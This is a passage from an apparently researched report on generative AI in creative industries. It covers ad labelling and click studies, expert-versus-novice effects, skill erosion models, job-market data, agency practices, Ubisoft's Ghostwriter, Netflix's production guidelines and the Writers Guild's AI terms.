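A label could therefore reverse the choice between AI and human work. In this campaign, unlabelled AI ads beat human ones, but labelled AI ads did much worse than both. Keeping a person involved didn't avoid the penalty. Human designs that AI had only modified also lost clicks when labelled, and the AI changes hadn't improved their results. If a firm has to disclose any use of AI, it should check whether a small AI edit is worth making.

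The loss may be larger or smaller in other settings. These ads were for cosmetics, where people may care more than usual about whether a picture is real. The effect could also depend on the wording of the label and how familiar people are with AI.

Viewers can also suspect that an image is AI-made when it has no label. Exner and colleagues asked people whether each Taboola image looked as though AI had made it. People rated more than 45% of the AI images in the comparison as definitely or probably human-made, and those images drew significantly more clicks than human-made ones. AI images that looked artificial had no such advantage.

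Strong colours made people suspect AI, while large faces and attractive composition made them think a person had made the image. But the researchers didn't randomly vary how artificial the images looked, so images that pass as human-made may get more clicks because they are better pictures. Removing bright colours from a bad image might make it look less artificial without making anyone want the product.

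More AI ads may pass as human-made as image models improve. Newer models are better at producing images that look human-made, according to a summary from the Technical University of Munich, though their images still vary in how artificial they look. For now, an advertiser can show a few unlabelled images to people outside the team and ask who or what made them. This costs little and may catch the images most likely to put viewers off.

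### What click rates cannot show

A click on an ad doesn't show that the person bought anything, or even noticed whose ad it was. Lee and colleagues had data on clicks but not on sales. Ju and Aral also measured how long visitors spent reading the think tank's report, and ads with better text did better on that measure too.

Click rates don't measure brand distinctiveness, which is whether people can tell a company's ads from its competitors'. A picture of a beautiful mountain lake might get an outdoor company many clicks and still look like its competitors' ads. In Daviet and Nishimura's system, the search for good layouts narrowed to a set of similar ones, while the styles stayed more varied. If rivals ran similar searches on the same customers, they might end up with similar layouts. Nobody has tested this, but the same danger appears in Raghavan's model of competing producers.

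An early click rate also doesn't show wear-out, the loss of response as people see an ad repeatedly. Ads in Exner and colleagues' full dataset ran for an average of 7.3 days. Lee and colleagues' campaign ran for four months, but its overall click rates don't show how response changed for people who saw the same ad many times. The AI images in Daviet and Nishimura's first test would lose their lead if repeated viewing cut their click rate by a third while the designer's held steady. However, these studies don't establish whether AI images wear out faster than a designer's.

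Variety over a year is even harder to judge from click rates. A split test compares ads that run at the same time and picks the one with the most clicks. A firm that does this every week may choose a good ad each time and still end the year having run fifty versions of one idea, because the tests don't measure whether each ad makes the next one look familiar.

A firm could compare AI-led and human-led campaigns by showing each to a different part of its audience for a year. It should keep the budgets equal and compare sales as well as clicks. It could also track how quickly response falls as people see the ads repeatedly, count the different ideas in each set of campaigns, and ask customers to name the brand with the logo hidden.

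## Effects on skilled workers

Hosanagar and Ahn advise managers to give stronger staff more creative control, because the better writers in their experiment seemed to lose more when AI took over the creative work. Other researchers have compared experts and non-experts directly, including professional designers. Which group gains depends largely on which part of the job AI takes over. Over time, staff who use AI every day may also lose some of the skill that made them valuable, and beginners may never acquire it.

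### Who gains while using AI

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked experts and non-experts to write advertising copy, some with a language model and some without. Some users had the model write most of the text as a "ghostwriter", and others used it as a "sounding board" for comments on copy they had already written. The researchers then ran the ads on major social media platforms and counted clicks.

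Non-experts wrote better ads with the sounding board, and their copy became closer in meaning to the experts'. The ghostwriter gave no significant benefit, and it made the experts' ads worse. Chen and Chan's analysis of the texts suggests that people anchored on the AI's draft. This harms experts more because they would otherwise have written something better. However, the ghostwriter was a model from 2024 or earlier, and experts might do well to keep more of a current model's draft.

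Designers show a different pattern. In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, Hou and colleagues (2025) had 192 students design a poster promoting a rural county in southeast China. The 84 design majors counted as experts and the other 108 students as novices. They spent about 10 minutes coming up with ideas and sketching them, then about 27 minutes turning one idea into a finished poster. The researchers randomly assigned them to use an AI image tool in the first stage, the second, both or neither. Three professional designers rated the work.

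At the idea stage, AI helped both experts and novices. It raised the novelty of their sketches by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale in one group and 0.8 in another, but it also made participants four to eight minutes slower. The size of the novelty benefit is uncertain because the gains differed even though both groups had the same help at that stage.

At the finishing stage, AI still improved the novices' posters, but design majors who used it took 57% longer than those who didn't, and their posters were no more creative. Screen recordings showed the majors using AI revising and redoing more of their work.

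Hou and colleagues blame expertise fixation, which means sticking with a familiar method even when a better one is available. They cite research in which strong chess players mostly chose a well-known five-step win when they could have won in three. In their view, the designers lost time trying to fit the AI's output into their usual way of working. But experts might also revise more because they notice flaws that novices miss, in which case the solution is a better tool rather than more flexible designers.

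In a second experiment, professional designers used an image tool that was cutting-edge at the time to make material promoting local products from low-income regions. As with the students, AI helped them with ideas but slowed the finishing. However, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a design process in which people and AI worked together, and found that it helped experienced designers mainly by improving the quality and precision of the result. Experienced designers therefore won't always lose time when they finish work with AI, and a manager could let them choose whether to use it.

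AI can also help the best staff most. Jia, Luo, Fang and Liao ran a field experiment in telephone sales in which AI did the routine part of the work and people did the rest. The most skilled salespeople gained most, presumably because their part of the work was where skill mattered.

#### How the same technology can narrow or widen gaps

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, give a formula that helps to explain these differences:

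output = (1 − u) × S + (α + βS − γu) × u

S is what a person produces without AI, and u is how heavily they use it, from 0 to 1. The gain α is the same for every user, while β measures how much the AI's contribution depends on the user's skill. The last term, γ, accounts for the smaller gains from further use, since people hand over the easiest tasks first.

Suppose a skilled writer produces 1.0 without AI and a less skilled one produces 0.5. Both use AI for half their work (u = 0.5), and γ is 0.2. The table compares a tool that does most of the job itself with one that depends on the user's judgment.

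| | Skilled writer | Less skilled writer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tool that does the job itself (α = 0.9, β = 0.3) | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Tool that relies on judgment (α = 0.3, β = 1.5) | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The less skilled writer does equally well with either tool. The skilled writer gains little from the first and a lot from the second, so the first tool narrows the gap between the writers and the second widens it. The gap stays the same when β = 1. A weaker version of the first tool would reproduce Chen and Chan's ghostwriter result. If α were 0.6, the skilled writer's output would fall to 0.90, while the less skilled writer's would still rise to 0.58.

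The values of α and β depend on how people work with a model as well as on the model itself, so the same AI system can have both effects in one office. Caosun and Aral cite Sarkar's research on programmers. When AI completed lines of code as people typed, less experienced programmers accepted more of its suggestions. When AI agents carried out larger tasks on instruction, experienced programmers accepted more of the agents' work, and their results were closer to what they had wanted.

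Weaker staff often gain a lot from AI when the task is easy to write down. Catrinescu (2026) reports in *The Capability Transfer* that AI improved the output of the least experienced customer-support agents by 34%, compared with 14% for the average agent. In the trial at Boston Consulting Group, consultants below the median gained 43% and those above it gained 17%.

These results mostly support giving stronger staff more control, but they don't support reserving a particular stage for them. The designers in Hou and colleagues' study benefited from AI at the idea stage, which Hosanagar and Ahn would keep for people. They lost time with it at the finishing stage, which AI handles when people lead ideation. The right to refuse AI's help at any stage may be more useful to skilled designers than having one stage reserved for them.

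### What remains when the AI is taken away

A person who works better with AI may have learned from it, become dependent on it, or neither. To find out which, researchers let people use AI for a while and then test them without it.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments with GPT-4o. In the first, 460 people thought of creative uses for three everyday objects, such as a shoe or a table. Some saw seven of the AI's ideas for each object, some saw seven strategies for finding their own, and the rest had no help. Everyone then played a video game for one minute and did the task for another object without help.

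People who had seen the AI's ideas did no worse in the final round than people who had never had help. Those who had seen the strategies produced ideas that were less original (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were more similar to one another.

In the second experiment, 640 people solved puzzles in which they had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Some people got the answer from GPT-4o, some got hints from it, and some got no help. On later puzzles without AI, the success rate of people who had received hints was 10.6 percentage points lower than that of people who had received no help, with a margin of error of about eight points. People who had received answers did about as well as those who had received no help.

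Many managers would expect the opposite, since coaching sounds better for people than handing them answers. The strategies and hints took more effort to read, so the coached participants may just have been more tired. They also received a fixed list, whereas Chen and Chan's sounding board responded to what each person had written. Because the gap was only one minute, the experiments can show that AI disrupts the next task but not that anyone lost a skill.

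#### After a week and after a month

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students for 30 days. Each day for the first week, the students listed creative uses for an object and proposed solutions to a product problem, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Half of them could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) on days two to six. Everyone worked unaided on days one and seven and in a follow-up on day 30.

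On day six, students using ChatGPT scored much higher for novelty than the others (39.8 compared with 14.8). The scores add up all of a person's ideas, so they rise with the number of ideas as well as their originality. On day seven, without ChatGPT, the former users scored 17.6 and the others 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.053).

The students had therefore lost the boost, but nothing suggests that five days with ChatGPT made them less creative than the others. In one of the preprint's tables, the former users are significantly ahead on two measures taken without AI, though the text reports no significant differences. With so many measures, one or two would probably reach significance by chance. A manager can conclude that a week of using AI doesn't train people to work better without it.

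The effect on variety lasted longer. On day one, answers were about equally similar in both groups, averaging 0.35 and 0.36. On day 30, average similarity was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, strategies from the AI had a similar after-effect, but ready-made ideas did not. People may forget particular suggestions but keep using the approach the AI showed them. If so, a firm can't fully restore variety by switching the AI off for one project. The evidence is limited because the ChatGPT experiment had a small sample and Kumar and colleagues' experiment had a delay of only one minute.

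#### Motivation and confidence

People may also enjoy unaided work less after using AI. According to Fortune (2025), Wu and colleagues ran four experiments with about 3,500 participants, who did tasks such as drafting an email, a Facebook post or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it. Their intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in a task for its own sake, fell by 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%.

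The two tasks were done one after the other, so part of the effect may come from the contrast between them. The experiments don't show whether staff who use AI daily become steadily less interested in their jobs. The tasks were also routine office work, and a copywriter may care more about a campaign than a volunteer does about a practice email.

Evidence from design is mixed. *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* found that ChatGPT made design ideation faster and more convenient, but linked it to weaker mental engagement and possibly to lower creative confidence. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that short-term use of generative AI did not broadly change participants' creative thinking. The ability to think of many different ideas rose among people new to the tools relative to experienced users, but this finding comes from a subgroup analysis, which is more likely to produce chance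 results.

#### Evidence from experienced professionals

The most direct measurement of how AI affects people with long experience comes from medicine. Studies of students who use ChatGPT for a week can't show this. Catrinescu describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres where doctors began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

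That is a large decline in a short time among people who already had the skill. But the study had no comparison group, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed to the decline. Spotting a growth on a screen depends on sustained attention, and it is unclear whether the ability to judge a headline would fade in the same way.

In a year-long study that Caosun and Aral also cite, cancer specialists became more productive with AI at first, but their judgment gradually dulled. The researchers called this "intuition rust". Comparable long studies of creative professionals are missing.

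*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews research linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but cautions that a survey taken at one point in time can't establish that anyone's skill has declined. People who dislike thinking problems through may simply adopt AI sooner.

### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral use a mathematical model to work out what could happen if AI does erode skill. It assumes that people get better at their work by doing it and get worse when AI does it for them. If P is the highest skill a person could reach, then:

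change in skill = κ × [P × (1 − u) − S]

The rate κ sets how quickly people learn and forget. Skill settles at P × (1 − u), where P is a person's potential and u is the share of their work they use AI for, so someone who uses AI for half their work ends up at half their potential.

The formula for output shows how AI can raise productivity at first and lower it later. In one of the cases Caosun and Aral plot, P, β and γ are all 1 and κ is 0.3 a year. If α is also 1, a person who cares moderately about the future, valuing next year's output about 10% less than this year's, would do best to choose u = 0.125.

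| | Skill | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Just after adopting AI | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| After about seven years | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| In the long run | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Output rises by 11% immediately, then falls back to its old level over about seven years and ends slightly below it. The person chose this knowing what would happen, because they value the early gains more than the small later loss. Caosun and Aral call the result a steady-state loss.

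This becomes a trap when a manager, rather than the worker, chooses how much to use AI. A manager who expects to leave in three years enjoys the early gains and avoids most of the later harm, so has reason to push AI use further than the worker would. In one of the paper's examples, a worker planning a ten-year career would set AI use at u = 0.14 and keep 86% of their potential skill. A manager with a three-year horizon would set it at 0.26, leaving the worker with 75%. If the difference between their horizons is large enough, the worker ends up worse off over a career than if the firm had never adopted AI.

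A worker may also value skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to find another job. That gives the worker one more reason to want less AI than the manager does.

#### Why juniors could lose most

In the model, the effect on juniors depends on β. When β is above 1, AI adds more for skilled users, so people who lose skill gain less from AI, use it less and recover. When β is below 1, AI mainly replaces skill, so less skilled people have more reason to rely on it. They then practise less and come to rely on it even more.

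If AI replaces skill strongly enough, staff split into two groups. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, anyone who starts below about a third of their potential drifts towards doing everything with AI and ends with no skill. Anyone who starts above that level eventually stops using AI and reaches their full potential. A slightly more impatient manager raises the dividing line, so a promising junior who would have reached full potential can lose all their skill instead.

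#### What is model and what is data

All these numbers come from equations whose settings were chosen for illustration. Caosun and Aral cite other researchers' evidence that AI can erode skill, but they didn't follow any workers themselves. Their prediction that juniors lose skills faster than experienced colleagues holds only under the conditions above, though Fast Company Middle East describes it as if it had been observed.

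The most important assumption is that people learn nothing from working with AI. A junior who compares a draft with the AI's comments, or sees why a senior rejected an AI headline, may learn something that counts as forgetting in the equation. Other models have similar assumptions. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) concludes that more AI always lowers skill in the long run in its model, but this follows largely from the assumption that AI's help and human effort are perfect substitutes.

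Caosun and Aral also assume that AI never improves, which matters a great deal because AI is improving quickly. If α in the example above were 1.5 instead of 1, the person would use AI three times as much. Skill would fall to 0.63 in the long run, but output would still be about 5% higher than before AI. So with better AI, a firm might lose more skill and still produce more than it did before AI. This is the best argument against spending heavily to preserve skills, at least for work the firm is sure AI will keep doing well.

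The argument is weaker when the firm still needs people to judge the work. According to the paper that presents the model, users check AI's output less carefully as they come to trust it. That would make their skill less valuable even before it declined. The model does not include this effect, so it may understate the problem.

### Assessing the remedies

In Fast Company Middle East, Aral suggests measuring staff skill separately from AI-assisted output, having people practise regularly without AI, and judging managers over longer periods. He also recommends that staff evaluate and reshape what AI produces instead of just accepting it. The advice is sensible, but most of it is based on the model, and the evidence varies from part to part.

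#### Practising without AI

In Caosun and Aral's model, practising without AI raises long-run skill by lowering u, the share of work that AI does. If AI does half of a copywriter's work each day, working without it one day in ten lowers its share from 50% to about 45%. Long-run skill then rises from 50% of potential to about 55%. Occasional practice days therefore do little for the skill of someone who uses AI heavily the rest of the time.

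The colonoscopy study is another reason for caution, because in the later period the doctors found fewer growths than before in the procedures they still did without AI. Doing some unaided work evidently didn't fully protect their skills, although they weren't following a training programme.

Practice may be more necessary as AI becomes more reliable. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who learn partly from good AI output and partly from taking over when AI fails. The largest share of the skill gap they can close in one period is proportional to π × (1 − π), where π is the chance that the AI works. That product is 0.25 when the AI works half the time and about 0.05 when it works 95% of the time. Because a very reliable AI rarely fails, workers get few natural chances to practise, so a firm has to create them.

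Practice also has drawbacks. In the same model, keeping a less skilled person involved lowers current output but increases their skill later. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that staff may also find unaided work duller just after using AI. A real project done from start to finish without AI might hold people's interest better than a regular exercise, though these experiments didn't test that.

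#### Measuring skill separately

Managers can't tell from AI-assisted work whether someone's own ability has changed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the large gap on day six almost disappeared on day seven. Twice a year, a firm could give staff a short brief to complete without AI and have the results rated by people who don't know who produced them.

One test per person would be too noisy, since a writer can have a bad day or a dull brief. Averages over several pieces or a whole team would be more reliable. The firm should also keep the tests similarly difficult and, if possible, include some staff who rarely use AI. Otherwise it might mistake the effect of a harder brief for a loss of skill. Testing would show whether the firm has a problem worth paying to fix, though it wouldn't preserve anyone's ability.

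#### Thinking before asking

There is some support for requiring people to write down their own ideas before using AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes studies in which programmers and students who handed the whole task to AI lost understanding of it, while some ways of working with AI preserved learning. It suggests that prompting people to think early in a task may keep them engaged with the material.

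Staying mentally involved while using AI does not always fully protect learning. In Shen and Tamkin's study of programming, which Caosun and Aral cite, people who delegated the work to AI learned least. Those who stayed mentally involved learned more, but still less than people who had no AI.

How an AI tool helps people also matters. Scott Pett, writing for Rice University's business school, recommends tools that ask questions and encourage people to elaborate instead of just giving answers. But Kumar and colleagues' coached participants did worse afterwards than people who had never had help, so a coaching tool may not build skill. A firm could test this by comparing two small groups on briefs done without AI after a few months.

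Writing down ideas before using AI takes little effort and may also help protect variety, so a firm could adopt the practice without waiting for proof that it preserves skill.

#### Judging managers over longer periods

In the model, a manager who looks further ahead chooses less AI, so evaluating managers over longer periods should help. Most firms can't wait seven years to judge a creative director, but they could include staff development in the annual review, for example by asking whether juniors' unaided work has improved and whether any of them can now lead a project. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) argues that there is a similar conflict in the design of AI tools, because those built to be helpful right away may weaken people's abilities over time.

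### Jobs for creative workers

Hiring can fall because AI has replaced people, because each person produces more, or because the economy has slowed. Employers can also change the skills they ask for without cutting jobs. The available records only partly distinguish between these possibilities, and most don't cover creative jobs specifically.

#### Writers, illustrators and designers

The clearest declines in demand are in freelance writing. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of online labour markets and reports that demand fell by 20% to 50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. Demand for AI-related work rose over the same period.

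AI's effect on demand for skilled work probably shows up sooner on freelance platforms than in employment. A client who used to buy a single product description can now get one from AI at almost no cost. A staff writer also talks to clients, knows the brand's history and fixes other people's copy, so a firm can't replace the whole job as easily. A 50% fall in freelance demand for a kind of writing therefore doesn't mean half of all writers will lose their jobs.

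The review has evidence that designers' tasks are changing. In Chinese job advertisements, employers asked less for easily replaced skills, including documentation and design, and more for broader ones such as creativity and problem-solving. These figures don't measure lost jobs, because a company could hire as many designers as before and describe the job differently.

There is less evidence on illustrators. Hou and colleagues cite Zhou and Lee's study of an art-sharing platform, where artists produced 25% more work after they began using AI. If buyers wanted the same amount of art as before, 20% fewer artists could make it. If lower prices led buyers to want 25% more, the number of artists could stay the same. The effect on jobs therefore depends on how much art buyers want, which the output figure doesn't measure.

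#### Juniors and seniors

Records on age and experience cover many more occupations. Catrinescu collects figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' analysis of US payrolls, along with job-advertising data.

| Measure | Younger or entry-level workers | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| US employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, November 2022 to June 2026 | 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed occupations (ages 22 to 25) | No comparable gap |
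| US job advertisements on Indeed, May 2026 compared with a year earlier | 7.5% fewer | 14.7% more |

The gap for young workers has grown from 15% a year earlier. Employers adjusted mostly through hiring, with little difference in pay. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work. In occupations where AI is used to assist workers, employment was flat or rising, and the gains went to experienced staff.

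Comparing occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones helps to rule out a general slowdown, which should affect both, but not a slump that hit the exposed occupations harder for other reasons, such as a cut in technology hiring. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD concludes that language models' role in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies adopting AI cut junior hiring by 13%, but that effects in Denmark were under 1%. Differences in labour laws, how firms use AI or how researchers measured its effects could explain the contrast.

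Catrinescu reports that 35% of advertisements for entry-level jobs now require AI skills, and that people with more than ten years' experience make up 30% of applicants. Graduates may therefore find it harder to get a first job even if the number of openings recovers.

#### Where future experts come from

If AI does the work juniors used to learn from, a firm may save money now but run short of experienced staff later. The Brookings commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who built their judgment before AI, and may not last once those experts are gone. In creative work, routine tasks such as writing twenty versions of a banner or resizing a layout are dull, but they give beginners many chances to see what a senior colleague accepts and why.

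Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the simulation, demand for juniors falls until 2027, then recovers as AI takes over more of what seniors do and firms can give that work to cheaper juniors who use AI. Juniors' share of staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly AI acquires expert judgment, which Catrinescu calls the hardest part of the model to estimate, so they aren't a forecast for an advertising agency.

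The simulation suggests that a firm that wants to keep producing its own experts has to give juniors some of the work that AI can't yet do and make them answerable for the results. An agency could put a junior in charge of a small client, with a senior colleague reviewing the work, instead of having the junior check AI drafts for everyone else. That would take up some of the senior's time, and once trained, the junior might take those skills to a competitor. This risk is one reason firms may train fewer people than the industry needs.

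## How creative workplaces divide the work, and the rules they follow

Agencies, game companies and film studios have had to divide work between people and AI without waiting for experiments. Their published rules and interviews with their staff show which arrangements are workable, which ones clients and colleagues accept, and what contracts and the law require. This evidence can't show whether an arrangement makes the work better or more varied, because nobody did the same projects under a different arrangement.

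Hosanagar and Ahn advise keeping people in charge of the early stages, but many workplaces use AI most freely for early concepts and restrict it most in finished work.

### Inside twelve creative agencies

Clarke and Joffe (2025) interviewed 17 people at 12 creative agencies in the United States and Canada between April and August 2024. The agencies ranged in size from 50 employees to more than 75,000. Eleven interviewees were creative directors or art directors. The interviewees described their own work with the tools available at the time, mainly ChatGPT. The researchers don't claim that the findings hold for agencies in general. Joffe works at Google, which sells generative AI.

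In the examples Clarke and Joffe give, the person responsible for a task also writes the prompts for it. One art director tells ChatGPT to act as a 35-year-old professional writer in the pharmaceutical field and gives it a PDF of the writing style. Another, who has a background in 3D design, asks for a building in the style of the architect Zaha Hadid, and says that typing "a wavy building" gives a totally different result. A researcher has ChatGPT sort customer support tickets into five categories, line by line, and treats it like "a really underpaid year one management consulting analyst".

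These people know what to ask AI for because they know pharmaceutical copy, architecture or data analysis. Their expertise may explain why their account sounds more hopeful than the results of Jo and Raghavan's trials, in which experience with AI did not increase variety.

People also kept the job of judging. A brand strategist explained that when the team decides whether to present an idea, the strategist speaks for the consumer and the account manager for the client. One creative director rehearses this discussion with ChatGPT, having it play the client's marketing executive and then the consumer. He gives it notes as he would a junior writer, for instance that a line tries too hard to sound young, then combines and rewrites the lines himself. Such a rehearsal can produce useful copy, but it is weak evidence of what the real client will think. In Huang and colleagues' team experiment, AI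 judges missed a difference that human specialists saw.

#### Which tasks moved

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First versions of copy | A junior writer | ChatGPT, with a creative director giving notes and rewriting |
| Retouching pictures | A designer, sometimes with extra people | The same designer, using the AI in Photoshop |
| Simple pictures for pitches | Someone searches for them online | Someone generates them from a prompt |
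| Audio ads in shops | A voice actor | An AI copy of the shop's familiar voice |
| Monthly product pictures | A photo shoot | The client's own staff, using the agency's prompts |

The audio ads show that an agency can rely heavily on AI when the client wants sameness. Shoppers in a grocery chain or pharmacy usually hear one person's voice, and brands like to advertise in that voice because listeners associate it with the shop. The agency made close AI copies of these voices. When a brand orders an ad, the agency generates the speech, and staff make sure it has pauses and breaths. Turnaround fell from 14 to 21 days to two or three days, and the agency now uses AI for half of this work.

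Another agency handed image-making over to its client. It was designing a brand for a consumer product, and the client didn't want to pay for a photo shoot every month. So the agency made a set of sample images, wrote prompts to go with them and added a small automated step for Adobe's Firefly and Photoshop. The client's staff now use this "little recipe" to make new pictures. Because every picture starts from the agency's original choices, the pictures should stay consistent, though they could also become repetitive.

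#### The work that AI added

Much of the new work is fixing the AI's output. A designer found that cotton flowers "turn into sludge" when Photoshop's AI makes a new version of a picture of them. Over a year she learned which words cause which errors, and she now gets retouching done without extra weeks or extra people. A copywriter who used ChatGPT for a case study about a grocery chain had to find roundabout ways of saying things, because almost any statement about the company would have failed its legal review.

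Agencies also had to write policies, explain them to clients and decide who may do what. One art director said that colleagues worry about "mowing someone's lawn", or doing another person's job uninvited. An art director who can produce passable copy in a minute may well upset the copywriter. Cui, Yuan and Liu (2025) also warn in *Exploring the Integration of Generative AI in Advertising Agencies* that AI can disrupt how creative professionals work and lead them to resist it.

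The IPA, the trade body for British advertising agencies, argues in *The new job titles AI is generating for adland* that AI is creating new and improved roles. Clarke and Joffe found in their interviews that the extra work mostly fell to people in existing roles. They see some merit in treating AI as a junior assistant, though they too raise the problem of how future senior staff will learn taste and judgment.

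#### What clients accept

One agency sends every client a policy on AI before work begins. Some clients are happy for it to use AI for concepts but don't want AI-made deliverables. The agency doesn't want to supply them either, because it charges for what its people add. An executive creative director said the agency used AI images a lot in pitches but had never released them to the public in finished work. As a copywriter understood the rules, nobody has to disclose AI in a pitch, but the agency has to disclose it once the work goes ahead. Other agencies may have different rules.

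Not every workplace draws this line, and the audio agency sells finished ads with AI voices. Workplaces that do draw it do so because of reputation and price. Clients may also have a commercial reason to refuse AI deliverables, because viewers in the cosmetics campaign clicked less on ads labelled as AI-made.

AI also lets agencies show clients an almost finished picture at the first pitch meeting, and one art director thinks this makes clients trust the agency more. It might also lead clients to settle on that picture before anyone has explored the alternatives. An agency could guard against this by showing several quite different pictures.

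### Ubisoft's Ghostwriter

Ubisoft's Ghostwriter drafts "barks", the short lines that minor characters say when a player walks past or starts a fight. Ubisoft's *The Convergence of AI and Creativity* (2023) and a report by Game Developer describe how it works:

1. A scriptwriter creates a character and chooses a subject for the lines. A man called Gaspard, for example, might talk about being hungry.
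2. The scriptwriter either writes the lines or asks Ghostwriter for them.
3. Ghostwriter offers two versions.
4. The scriptwriter accepts a line, edits it or drops it.
5. The tool learns from the choice. Over thousands of choices, its suggestions get better.

Ubisoft's arrangement is close to the one that the story and hypothesis experiments did not test, in which a person plans, AI drafts and the person revises. Ubisoft also limits AI to minor dialogue, and says its aim is to give writers more time for the main story.

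PocketGamer.biz's *Ubisoft clarify the use of AI-script writing Ghostwriter* reports that Ben Swanson, who created the tool, said Ubisoft's own writers had asked for it. These accounts date from the tool's launch in March 2023, when PocketGamer.biz reported that Ubisoft had not yet put it to use. Ubisoft said at the time that its focus had shifted to helping game productions adopt it. The accounts are therefore good evidence of how a company can divide the work, but they don't cover how well the division turned out.

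Other game writers were unconvinced. Alanah Pearce, a writer at Sony Santa Monica, thought editing AI dialogue sounded far more time-consuming than writing it, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Ubisoft is developing an AI tool ‘that aims to support scriptwriters’*. She could be right about skilled writers, since the design majors in Hou and colleagues' experiment also lost time when they finished their work with AI.

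The fifth step could make barks more alike, although Ubisoft wants them to sound different from one another. If scriptwriters tend to pick the more familiar of two lines, the tool may offer more familiar lines over time, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' account of post-training. Ubisoft also built a website called Ernestine, where teams can make their own models for Ghostwriter. This might at least keep one game's characters from sounding like another's.

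### Netflix's practice and its rules for partners

*Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) reports that Netflix used generative AI on about 300 titles in the first half of 2026. Most of this use was in post-production, the stage after filming. Productions used AI to enlarge crowds and to make historical battle scenes and establishing shots. The documentary series *The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, which Netflix says took half the time and cost half as much as other methods.

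Netflix co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that, without AI, many productions would have left such shots out because they couldn't afford them. If so, AI added shots to these titles without taking work from anyone, but that is the company's own account. In Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026), Sarandos also says that "movies are being made by people who make movies".

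Netflix issued guidance in August 2025 that tells its production partners when they may use generative AI. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes it at length. A producer has to tell Netflix about any intended use, then check five conditions:

- The output doesn't copy identifiable features of material that the production doesn't own.
- The tool doesn't store production data, reuse it or train on it.
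- The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and won't be in the finished programme.
- AI doesn't replace or create performances, or do union-covered work, without consent.

If all five conditions hold, telling Netflix may be enough. If any fails, or the producer isn't sure, the producer has to ask for guidance and may need written approval. Some uses always need written approval, including AI material in the finished programme and using AI to create a main character or a fictional setting central to the story. Netflix gives the example of a second killer doll for *Squid Game*. Digital copies of real performers need the performer's documented consent, so a Netflix production that wanted to clone a voice, as the audio agency did, would first need the speaker's agreement.

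Netflix's guidelines make it easy for a production manager to use AI early in a production. An art department that generates rough pictures to discuss a film's mood usually only has to tell Netflix. If the same department wants to hang an AI-made painting on the wall of a set, it needs written approval. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* also reports that Netflix generally considers AI acceptable for generating ideas within its guidelines.

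Productions can still use AI with approval, as the 17 minutes of footage in *The American Experiment* show. Netflix's guidance is meant mainly to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. In Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*, the copyright lawyer Mark Lezama says the guidance can reduce legal and reputational risk if partners comply. The conditions about performers and union work also protect people's jobs and pay. Quality is covered only briefly, in a requirement that AI-made designs meet the same creative standards as any others.

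Others in Hollywood want a broader commitment to human control. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, describes a framework for human-controlled AI, drawn up in private talks among actors, Oscar winners, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. The producer Kathleen Kennedy convened the talks, and Rushfield took part.

### The Writers Guild's terms

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, negotiated terms on AI with the studios in 2023, after a strike. The WGA says its current agreement, which runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030, keeps all the AI protections from 2023.

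Under the terms, AI isn't a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the category of writing that the agreement covers. WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023) gives the full text and explains how this affects pay. Suppose a studio has AI produce a screenplay and hires a writer to rewrite it. The studio has to pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, rather than the lower minimum for a rewrite, plus the extra sum due when a writer starts with no assigned material. A second writer hired to rewrite the first writer's version can get the ordinary rewrite fee.

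A manager at a company covered by the agreement therefore has several duties:

- Tell writers when material they receive comes from AI or includes AI-generated text.
- Pay and credit the writer as though the unpublished AI material didn't exist.
- Don't make writers use a program such as ChatGPT to write. The company may require software that doesn't write, such as a plagiarism checker.
- Decide whether to allow AI when a writer wants to use it, since writers need the company's consent.
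- Meet the union at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how the company uses AI.

WGA (2026) adds a rule that a company must notify the union in writing when it sells an outside firm a licence to train a commercial AI system on writers' scripts. The union can ask to discuss payment.

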